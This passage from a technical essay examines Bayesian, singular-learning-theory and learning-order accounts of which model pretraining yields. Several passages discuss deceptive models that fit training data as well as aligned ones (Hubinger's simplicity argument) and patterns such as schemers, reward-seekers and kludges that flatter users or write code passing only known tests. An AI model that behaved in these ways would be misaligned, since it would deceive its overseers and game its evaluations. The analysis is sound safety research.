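That is the length of a few novels. A corpus of 33 trillion tokens is 48 million times longer, so by the end of it the prior would determine the choice only between hypotheses whose average losses differ by less than about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

Bayesian weighting is much stricter than a near-best set with a tolerance of 0.1. The model that can't add has a loss 0.00046 nats per token higher, or about 15 billion nats over the whole corpus, which is too much for any ordinary prior preference to offset. But an aligned model and its deceptive double still give the data the same likelihood, so the data leave their prior ratio unchanged, and the third step of Hubinger's inference holds for Bayesian weighting too.

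A tempered posterior divides the exponent by a temperature *T*, giving each hypothesis the weight *P(f)* e^(−nL(f)/T). *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) explains that a temperature above 1 strengthens the prior, while one below 1 concentrates the weight on hypotheses that fit the data well. At a temperature of a million, the 1,000-bit advantage would last for 693 billion tokens. In the experiments of *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), deep networks predicted best at temperatures below 1. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) attributes this effect to underfitting by the ordinary posterior, and shows that a colder posterior is an ordinary posterior with a different prior and likelihood. Developers don't choose a temperature for pretraining, so anyone who describes it with a tempered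 posterior has to justify the value they pick.

### Free energy

A hypothesis can occupy a large or small region of weight space, and the region's posterior probability depends on its size as well as its loss. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out how size and loss together determine this probability in *singular learning theory*. A model is singular if, for example, many weight settings compute the same function, so that the lowest loss occurs along whole curves or surfaces. Neural networks are singular in this way. If a network multiplies a number by zero, the weights that produced the number can change without affecting the output.

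The *free energy* of a region *W* is the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight before rescaling:

$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw,$$

where φ is the prior over weights and *Lₙ* is the average loss on *n* examples. Lower free energy means more posterior weight. A difference of 10, for example, corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

If the volume within ε of the minimum is *c*ε^λ, the integral comes to

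$$e^{-nL_n(w^*)} \times \frac{c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{n^{\lambda}},$$

where *w*\* is the best setting in the region and Γ is an extension of the factorial, with Γ(4) = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. For class A in the table this gives a weight of 1/*n*, and for class B a weight of 600/*n*³, leaving out the loss factor that they share. Class B has 24 times the weight of class A after 5 examples, but class A has 17 times the weight of class B after 100. The amount of data thus does the work of the tolerance, and no one has to choose a tolerance separately.

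Taking the negative logarithm of the integral gives the main terms of Watanabe's formula:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The full formula also subtracts a term in log log *n* if the volume has a logarithmic factor, as it does for *a*²*b*², and adds a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off between loss and λ. With little data, the posterior can favor a region with a small λ despite its higher loss. At a critical sample size, the posterior can shift abruptly to a region with lower loss and larger λ.

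Suppose region C has a loss lower by 0.000001 nats per token than region D, but its λ is higher by 1,000. Region C wins once

$$10^{-6}\,n > 1{,}000 \log n,$$

which happens after about 2.4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. A modern pretraining corpus passes that point early. At 33 trillion tokens, region C's advantage in loss is worth 33 million nats, against a penalty of only 31,000 for its higher λ. The calculation leaves out the terms that don't grow with *n*. They can be large in a network with billions of weights, so the real crossing point could be far from this one.

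λ matters much more when regions have equal loss. A difference of 1 in λ changes the posterior odds by a factor of *n*, which is 33 trillion for the same corpus. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the prior over weights affects the free energy only through terms of constant size, although these can matter when *n* is small. At 33 trillion tokens, a prior advantage of 1,000 bits changes the odds as much as a difference of about 22 in λ.

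Hubinger's argument from simplicity relies on deceptive models being simpler to specify. If the posterior is the right guide, the argument would instead have to show that the weights that implement deception have a smaller λ, which a short description doesn't guarantee. Levine notes that the theory doesn't ensure that the solution with the smallest λ does what its developers intended. It could be a shortcut that imitates the intended behaviour only on the training distribution.

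### What the formula assumes

Levine states the theorem for independent examples from a single fixed source that the model can represent exactly. The loss must be real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), the prior must be positive throughout the weight space, and the variance of a log-probability ratio near the optimum must be at most a constant times its mean. The number of examples, *n*, must also grow without limit while the network stays the same size.

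One-pass training comes closer to meeting some of these conditions than repeated training does, because each batch is new. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) avoids this problem by treating a context and its whole continuation as one example. Changes to the data mixture during the run still violate the assumption that all the data comes from a single source.

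Probably no current network can represent the source of its text exactly. The local version of the formula, for the region around one minimum, compares losses at that minimum and doesn't need the entropy of the source. But in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), this version requires that the chosen point have the lowest loss in its region and that no equally good point there have a smaller λ.

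Undertrained models don't meet the first of these conditions, because a run that stops while the loss is still falling hasn't reached a minimum. Even the definition of λ fails at a saddle, where the loss can fall in some directions and rise in others. Levine explains that the volume of nearby weights with a loss no higher than the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero, and lists the right replacement as an open problem.

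Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless estimate λ throughout training. They sample weights near a checkpoint from a tempered posterior, with a penalty for moving away from the checkpoint, and measure how far the average loss of the samples exceeds the checkpoint's loss. If many nearby weights have almost as low a loss, the difference is small and so is the estimate. With a strong enough penalty, the method gave stable results for a language model with about 3 million parameters. A stable estimate can help track a network's development, but it may not be the λ in the theorem, and it can't be used to place an unfinished model in Watanabe's ranking.

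The number of tokens may also be too small for the formula to apply. Levine gives λ/*n* as the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner on new data, for large *n*, and λ can't exceed half the number of parameters. For Chinchilla, the largest value this allows is

$$\frac{35 \times 10^{9}}{1.4 \times 10^{12}} = 0.025 \text{ nats per token.}$$

The Chinchilla scaling law puts the loss from finite training text at 0.16 nats, more than six times as much. That term also falls more slowly than λ/*n*. Its fitted exponent is 0.28, so doubling the data reduces it by only 18%, whereas λ/*n* would halve. Either pretraining is far from the large-*n* limit, or gradient descent learns less from each token than a Bayesian would, or both. We can't tell which from the scaling law.

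### How long it takes to reach the posterior

The formula describes a posterior, but training produces one set of weights. The two are connected exactly in one case, Langevin training, which is a form of gradient descent that adds random noise to every update. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) gives the standard derivation. If training runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights in a region equals that region's posterior probability, and the noise level sets the temperature.

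This result requires a long training run, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which also relies on it, notes. The paper's theory also matched networks trained with Adam, but only because the training procedure discarded runs that got stuck at poorer minima and would not have matched the posterior. A developer with one pretraining run can't filter out failures this way.

In the quadratic example with eleven weights, a short run brings only some of the weights to their long-run distribution. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the ten steep weights get there within a few dozen updates. The flat weight's long-run distribution has a standard deviation of 7 units around its best value, but after 1,000 updates the weight is still about 40 units from that value on average. It would take about 18,000 updates to bring the average within one standard deviation. A posterior can therefore describe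 a run well in the steep directions while giving little information about where the run will be in the flat ones.

Some evidence still suggests that Bayesian inference and SGD correspond loosely. Hoogland and colleagues cite a study of small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input, in which both processes switched rapidly from one way of encoding the data to another. But Levine describes the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a central open question, and results from small networks trained for a long time are only indirect evidence about a large network trained in a single pass.

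### The running loss as Bayesian evidence

One-pass training does resemble Bayesian learning in a way that repeated training doesn't. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a dataset is the probability of its first example, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In logarithms,

$$\log P(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The left side is the *log evidence*, the logarithm of the total probability that a model class and its prior assign to the data. The negative of each term on the right is a one-step-ahead loss, the loss on an example the learner has not yet used.

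We can check this with the four hypotheses about coloured shapes. Before any data, the hypotheses that predict "yes" for a red circle have a combined weight of 0.8. After that example, those that predict "no" for a blue square have a combined weight of 0.5. The product, 0.4, is the combined prior weight of the two hypotheses that fit both examples. The losses on the two examples, 0.22 and 0.69 nats, add up to the negative log evidence, 0.92 nats after rounding.

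A one-pass run gives a sum of the same kind. The developers measure the loss on each batch before the model learns from it, so the training losses add up to the total loss from predicting the corpus in order. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed evaluating forecasters this way in 1984 and called the approach *prequential*, short for predictive sequential. The losses from a second pass would not measure the same thing, because the model would already have trained on the text it was predicting.

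The sum also has a practical interpretation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes how Alice can send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have, if each starts with a copy of the same untrained network. Alice encodes each label using the network's current prediction, and then both update their copies in the same way. Bob ends up with all the labels and the same trained network as Alice, although she never sent any weights.

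Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured the length of such a code. The labels of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories take 166,000 bits if every category is treated as equally likely. Their best prequential code used 45,300 bits, compared with 89,000 for the best code based on an approximate Bayesian posterior. However, they retrained their networks at a series of checkpoints on all the labels sent so far, so training took more than one pass and early images influenced many updates.

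A language model's running loss is the length of a real code for its corpus. It equals the Bayesian negative log evidence only if each prediction averages over the whole posterior, which a single network doesn't do. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) works out the difference for predictions from one random draw from the posterior. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and give the next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Choosing one of them at random gives an average loss of 1.20 nats. With single draws, the summed loss therefore overstates the negative log evidence, and the excess measures how much each example changes the posterior.

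Earlier researchers had shown that gradient descent can supply these draws for linear models and infinitely wide networks. The procedure starts from random weights and trains to convergence on the first example, then on the first two, and so on. Lyle and colleagues used this result to prove that, in these cases, the losses on each next example add up, on average, to at least the negative log evidence. They only conjectured a similar connection for ordinary networks trained with SGD. In their experiments, networks with a lower sum of training losses tended to have better final test accuracy.

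Blier and Ollivier explain that prequential and Bayesian codes have nearly the same length in the long run if strong assumptions hold, such as that the data come from the model and that different weights always give different predictions. They add that deep learning models usually satisfy none of these assumptions. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* shows that the two kinds of code can differ significantly in length when the true distribution lies outside the model, even if the prequential code uses the best-fitting weights at every step.

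The log evidence measures how well a whole architecture, with its prior, predicts the data, which is why Lyle and colleagues use it to compare architectures. The exact-fit picture is instead about the hypothesis that training selects, and two runs could have the same summed loss but finish with different hypotheses.

### What the running loss shows about the final model

Some researchers try to estimate the finished model's complexity from the running loss by subtracting the final model's loss on the same data from the total code length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the remainder to estimate the model's description length, so by this measure a simple model is one that a network learns quickly. On a plot of loss against examples, the remainder is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

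The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of that area. If the loss during the run followed the fitted data term, and the final model did about as well on old text as on new text, the area would be 0.06 nats per token. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, that is about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or 1.8 bits per parameter, which is well within the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. However, the law compares finished runs and isn't meant to describe the loss during a single run.

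The prequential code encodes only the labels, not the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the remainder, averaged over possible training sets, is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, but only when the network nearly interpolates its data. This condition is mild for image classifiers, but a pretrained language model doesn't meet it. The 1.8 bits per parameter therefore measures how much the model improved during the run and has no proven relation to the length of the model's shortest description.

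### The same objective as Bayes

Aitchison (2024) argues in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* that one-pass training gives developers the main benefit of Bayesian methods without having to use those methods. When a network trains repeatedly on a finite dataset, it reaches the lowest training loss by being certain of every recorded answer. Bayesian methods counteract this overconfidence by weighting many possible sources of the data by their posterior probability and choosing the predictions with the lowest expected loss on new examples. These predictions are the weighted average of the possible sources' predictions.

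One-pass training follows unbiased estimates of the gradient of the expected loss on new text, so ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which raises the probability of the observed tokens, already works to reduce the loss that Bayesian inference is meant to minimize. Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian methods to improve the calibration of pretrained models or reduce their overfitting. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's next-token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining.

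The argument convincingly explains why one-pass training doesn't overfit, but it doesn't establish which weights training will reach. Aitchison claims only that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate will find a "(local) optimum" of the expected loss. There may be many such optima, and training of a large model stops before reaching one. In the quadratic example, runs with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 had the same objective but ended in clearly different places.

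Bayesian averaging and SGD may not use the data equally well, even when they share an objective. The Bayesian average is the best possible prediction from the examples seen so far, given the prior. SGD takes one step for each batch, and its final predictions depend on how far those steps have moved the weights. For this reason, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves one set of results for the weights with the highest likelihood on the training data and another for one-pass SGD on a linear model of text. Its basic analysis of SGD requires a learning rate that shrinks as the sequences get longer.

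A Bayesian average may also be a prediction that no single setting of the weights can produce. Training can therefore share an objective with Bayesian inference without producing a model that is a draw from the posterior or its most probable member. An argument about which hypothesis the posterior favours doesn't apply to the finished model without some further reason.

### Order and memory

*Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning* (2025) shows that a Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or one example at a time. The likelihoods have the same product in any order, so the first example counts as much as the last. In gradient descent, the order can affect both the result and how much each example counts.

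Suppose the one-weight cat model trains once on three sentences, two ending in "mat" and one in "sofa". It starts with a probability of 0.5 for "mat" and uses a learning rate of 1. The Bayesian in the table starts by treating every probability of "mat" from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Order of the last words | Gradient descent's final probability of "mat" | Bayesian prediction of "mat" |
|---|---|---|
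| mat, mat, sofa | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| mat, sofa, mat | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| sofa, mat, mat | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Continuing at the same rate would not give the three sentences equal influence. Near a probability of one half, each further update reduces an earlier update's effect on the weight by about a quarter. After ten more updates, about 6% of that effect would remain. Hayes and colleagues found that traces of early passages faded during their one-epoch run, which is consistent with this.

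A falling learning rate can make the influence of earlier examples last longer in gradient descent. For a quadratic loss along a single direction with curvature *h*, a rate of 1/(*hk*) at update *k* makes the weight equal to the plain average of the values that minimize each example's loss, so every example counts equally, regardless of order. Levine points to a more general result by Khan and Rue, who derived SGD and many other optimizers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule.

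One schedule can't do this for every direction, though. With the rate set for curvature *h*, a direction a thousand times flatter would still have about 99% of its initial distance to cover after a million updates. Adam and Muon reduce the problem by using recent gradients to take relatively larger steps in flat directions, but they don't reproduce the posterior. In directions where training hasn't converged, the final weights still depend on the initial weights and the order of the text.

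## Can the order of learning take its place?

If the finished weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the text, a theory of pretraining could describe the training process instead of a set of candidate hypotheses. Such a theory would have to predict which abilities a network acquires first, how long each one takes, and which are still missing when training ends.

### A distribution over training runs

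Suppose a developer fixes the architecture, the corpus, the learning-rate schedule and the stopping point. The initial weights and the order of the text then depend on the *seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Apart from small hardware effects, each seed leads to one finished model. Choosing the seed at random therefore gives a probability distribution over finished models:

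$$P(f) = \Pr_{\text{seed}}\left[\text{training from this seed ends at } f\right].$$

This distribution exists for any training procedure, whether or not the runs fit their data or reach a minimum. Mingard and colleagues estimated one for digit classifiers using only runs that reached zero training error, but the definition doesn't require that restriction. High path dependence means the distribution is spread over models that differ in ways we care about.

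The definition alone yields no predictions. The developer of a large model usually pays for one training run and so sees one draw from the distribution. A useful theory has to identify what runs with most seeds have in common, and several researchers have looked for this in the order in which models learn things.

### What sets the order

A *circuit* is a group of weights that carry out one computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit when doing so lowers the loss on the current batch. The average push to strengthen it is roughly the share of tokens on which it helps, multiplied by how much a small change to it improves the prediction on those tokens. A circuit that helps on one token in a thousand therefore gets about the same push as one that helps a tenth as much on one token in a hundred.

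The push can also depend on what the network has already learned. Suppose a circuit has two parts in sequence, with strengths *a* and *b*, and affects the prediction by *a* × *b*. The slope with respect to *b* is proportional to *a*, so training can't strengthen the second part while the first is at zero. If both start at 0.001, they grow exponentially, because each speeds up the other. Halfway through the time it takes them to reach 1, each is only about 0.03 and their product is 0.001, so the loss has hardly moved. If training on other text had already raised *a* to 1, *b* would reach 1 about seven times as fast.

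*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports delays of this kind in single-epoch training. The networks gradually built internal features while still performing poorly on both training and test examples, then suddenly mastered the task. Unlike in grokking, they didn't memorize the training set first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) also cites work in which broad training supplied the skills that a narrow skill builds on.

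### A common skill and a rare one

Suppose one skill, such as closing a quotation, helps to predict 1 token in 100, and another, such as converting between two obsolete units of measurement, helps to predict 1 token in 10 million. Each skill has one weight, as in the cat model, and the network begins by giving the right token a probability of 0.01. It trains by plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, using the same number of updates (about 447,000) and the same batch size (about 100 million tokens) as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

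An update raises a skill's weight *w* by *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of tokens that use the skill and *q* is the probability of the right token. For small steps, *w* + *eʷ* therefore grows by *p* at every update. It must grow by 15.8 for *q* to rise from 0.01 to 0.9.

| | Common skill | Rare skill |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per update | 1 million | 10 |
| Uses in the whole run | 450 billion | 4.5 million |
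| Updates needed to reach a probability of 0.9 | 1,600 | 158 million |
| Probability of the right token at the stop | 0.9998 | 0.0104 |
| Reduction in average loss from fully learning it | 0.046 nats | 0.00000046 nats |

The network learns the common skill in the first 1% of the run. When training stops, it has learned almost nothing of the rare skill, although the text contained 4.5 million uses of it. A different learning rate would change both learning times by the same factor. So to learn the rare skill before training stops, the network would have to learn the common one in fewer than five updates.

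Gradient descent leaves out the rare skill because each update moves the weight so little. A Bayesian would learn it, because knowing it saves about 4.6 nats on each use, or about 21 million nats over the whole run.

Adam could weaken this conclusion, since its steps depend much less on the size of the gradient. If the rare skill had a weight to itself, ten uses per update would be enough for Adam to move that weight at about 95% of the common skill's speed. But in a real network many skills share the same weights, so Adam scales its steps mainly to the gradients from other tokens, and the rare skill's contribution is small by comparison.

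### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of this kind to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly. They conjectured that prediction depends on many indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called *quanta*. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most useful ones first. The share of tokens that use the *k*th quantum follows a power law:

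$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when used, a model that has learned the first *n* quanta has an excess loss proportional to *n*^(−α). For single-epoch training, Michaud and colleagues suggested that the number of updates needed to learn a quantum might be proportional to 1/*p*, as in the two-skill example. After *S* updates, the network would then have learned a number of quanta proportional to *S*^(1/(α+1)).

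They measured an α of about 0.083 from the losses of language models of different sizes. With that value, a network given ten times as many updates would learn 8.4 times as many quanta, but its excess loss would fall by only 16%. Most of the later quanta are needed too rarely to affect the average loss much, so two models with nearly the same loss could differ by many quanta.

In this theory, repeated training is limited by the number of examples in the training set, because a quantum needs some minimum number of them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same reasoning when it notes that more passes over a corpus don't create new rare skills. A single pass can instead be limited by the speed of learning, even when examples are plentiful.

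Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which required the networks to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, while the average loss over all 500 declined smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, even though the researchers trained them with Adam.

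The evidence from language was weaker. To look for quanta in a model with 19 million parameters (not counting its token embeddings), the researchers grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could be because most tokens depend on several quanta, but the researchers acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also acknowledged that skills may depend on one another, whereas their theory orders them by frequency alone.

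### Later tests of the order

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed individual held-out tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, fell over a short stretch of training, and settled on a lower plateau. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called its midpoint the token's learning time. The learning times approximately followed a power law, with many early and progressively fewer late. From this distribution and one shape shared by all the drops, the researchers could reconstruct how fast the average loss fell. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model, in more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

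The S-shaped curve can represent only one drop, so it can't distinguish a token that depends on one skill from a token that depends on several learned close together. An intervention gives stronger evidence that learning times capture something real. Wang and colleagues measured learning times in a reference run, then gave more weight to text with many tokens that the reference model had learned between updates 2,000 and 3,800. When they continued training from update 2,000 on the new mixture, held-out loss fell 11% faster than it did with the original mixture.

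Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also tested prerequisites in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They gave the tasks to saved checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families trained on different data, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations and finding facts in a passage, and learned multi-step arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders averaged 0.81 across pairs.

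In 54 of 76 comparisons, the chained task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it came before only one of them, and in 3 it came before both. Some of these exceptions may reflect how the tasks were posed, since the three strongest all involved naming a word's first letter. The agreement between models also depended on the fixed accuracy threshold, and dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last in its order, so part of the correlation comes from models failing at the same tasks.

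The assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/*p* has done less well. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more updates. The paper's rival Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts that loss falls as fast with updates as with parameters. This prediction seems closer to published results, although the paper doesn't claim that Domino fully describes them either.

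The choice between them would not change the outcome in the two-skill example. If the frequencies followed the −1.083 power law and skills were learned one at a time at a steady pace, the rare skill's position in the list would be about 41,000 times the common skill's, and it would still take about 65 million updates to learn.

The opposition between tokens' gradients that Mircea and colleagues described was already strong at the start of training. A circuit's growth therefore depends both on how useful it is and on how much its changes worsen predictions of other tokens. This is another reason why frequency predicts the order of learning only approximately.

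### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for larger steps in development. They treated plateaus in their estimates of the learning coefficient λ as boundaries between stages, then checked what had changed in the network during each stage. They studied two networks. One was their two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned a regression task, in which it saw pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from a random linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input.

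| Network | Updates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| | 900–6,500 | It began to use the position of tokens and learned common three- and four-token phrases |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Components formed that look back at the previous token |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Components formed that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
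| | After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |
| Regression network | 0–1,000 | It learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to infer the rule from the examples |
| | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | It became worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero |
| | After 320,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

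In the language model, the components that look back at previous tokens and those that copy what followed form a single circuit. They began to work together during the second stage, before the model's output measurably changed. We would expect this kind of hidden preparation from a circuit with two parts.

Between 40,000 and 320,000 updates, the regression network's predictions on ordinary inputs kept improving, but it got worse at inferring the rule from unusually large ones. A developer who stopped at 40,000 updates would have had a model with slightly higher loss but better behaviour outside the usual range, and could not have detected that difference from the loss on ordinary inputs.

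Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues present the two networks as case studies and don't claim that the stages are universal. λ is only correlated with development in these experiments, and smaller changes may not produce a plateau.

### Fifty runs of the same models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones to measure how much depends on chance, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed set both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches. All runs used the same corpus and schedule and lasted 143,000 updates.

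Average performance varied little between seeds, but individual answers varied considerably. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for identical answers. κ peaked at about 0.7 near update 1,000, probably because all the models were making the same early mistakes, then settled at about 0.5 from update 10,000. If two models would agree on a quarter of their answers by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Many of these small models were partly guessing, so some of the disagreement may not reflect stable differences in what they had learned.

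In two runs at 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), training loss spiked and accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues divided training into five states using statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their size and variance. The stable runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers left the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell and later returned to an earlier state.

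Despite this early departure, the researchers could reliably predict a run's final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 updates. The prediction from the complete sequence of states was almost perfect for the 410-million-parameter runs (R² = 0.99), but it was based on ten runs, two of which differed sharply from the rest.

### Predicting a run before it happens

The main objection to a process account is that it predicts little until someone has watched the run. A prior over hypotheses, if correct, would rank the possible outcomes before training began, whereas an order of learning found by testing checkpoints describes what has already happened. Liu and colleagues did predict learning curves for chained tasks they had left out of the analysis, with an average R² of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. But they used the same model's learning curves on other tasks, so the run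 had to happen first.

The order of learning is often similar across similar runs, so a developer can watch cheap runs to learn about an expensive one. Liu and colleagues found that model families learned their test tasks in a similar order, even when trained on different data. Wang and colleagues tracked example tokens in three independent runs and found that each token was learned at a similar time in all three. None of the 40 PolyPythias runs below 410 million parameters was an outlier. Michaud and colleagues also suggest a way to forecast without an earlier run, by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the corpus.

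Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones, however. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the learning order of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model correlated at 0.93 with that of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but at only 0.64 with that of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Both unstable PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, so someone who had trained only the smaller models would have seen no such failures. Even the 13-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

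Small runs are most informative about common skills, which many of them learn at similar points. They can't show when a larger model will learn a skill too rare for any of them to pick up. Two models that learn skills in the same order can also still answer a particular question differently, as the κ of 0.5 shows. The process account therefore has good evidence for some broad features of the distribution over runs, but much less for the details of any one model.

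### From skills to motivations

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, applied the idea of selection during training to what an AI system is trying to do. Their *behavioral selection model* (December 2025) concerns *cognitive patterns*, the computations inside a system that drive its actions. It predicts that a pattern is more likely to shape behaviour after training if the actions it leads to during training cause training to preserve or strengthen it. Mallen's follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes a causal graph that traces an action through its consequences, such as a reward, to the pattern's influence once the system is in use.

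The post lists three kinds of pattern that do well by this measure. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. *Schemers* pursue that influence to serve some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happen to earn reward, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests. At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training, but could produce very different behaviour afterwards.

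Selection can't rank patterns that behave identically. Suppose each pattern's influence grows exponentially at a rate set by how strongly training reinforces it. A pattern that starts with a thousandth of a rival's influence, but whose growth rate is higher by 0.01 per update, catches up after about 690 updates. If the two rates are equal, the ratio stays at a thousand to one no matter how long training lasts. Predicting which pattern wins therefore requires a prior, an assumption about how readily each pattern arises and how much influence it starts with. Bayesian weighting also requires a prior, but uses likelihood where this model uses reinforcement.

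The model is most useful for reinforcement learning, where a system's actions affect the rewards it receives. In pretraining, the next token is already fixed, so a pattern can gain influence only by helping to predict it. The model then reduces to the account in which circuits grow when they lower the loss. Frequency and prerequisites affect which patterns are available when reinforcement learning begins.

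Mallen considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term but says it has two large omissions. It ignores how a system's motivations might change when the system reflects on them, which he thinks could turn out to be the main influence. It also leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations arise. The order of learning could explain some of these, but the experiments on skills, tokens and stages measured what models could predict or do, not when a motivation appeared.

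## Do fine-tuning and repeated data bring the exact-fit set back?

Developers may repeat pretraining text when fresh text runs short, and they often fine-tune the pretrained model for several epochs on a small set of examples. A network that trains many times on a fixed dataset it has the capacity to memorize could in principle fit that dataset exactly.

### How many passes help

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. When the researchers trained a 300-million-parameter network for more and more epochs, its held-out loss fell at first and then rose. Adding parameters also stopped helping. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size.

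Much stronger weight decay solved the second problem. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter network and 3.2 for the two largest. With these values and 8 to 16 epochs, held-out loss fell steadily as the networks grew. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that the best weight decay also rises with the number of epochs, by about 58% for each doubling. Stronger weight decay makes it harder for the network to fit accidental details of its text, so the best settings make an exact fit harder as repetition increases.

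Other experiments used little or no weight decay and looked for the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) trained networks on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 75 million tokens, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) used a billion.

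| Experiment | Different tokens | Parameters | Epochs at lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 million | 85 million | about 14 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 85 million | about 9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 11 million | 21 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 680 million | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues | 75 million | 150 million | 16 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million | 15.3 |
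| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.6 |

On a fixed corpus, larger networks reach their best held-out loss sooner. Chai and Xiong explain this with a single quantity,

$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U},$$

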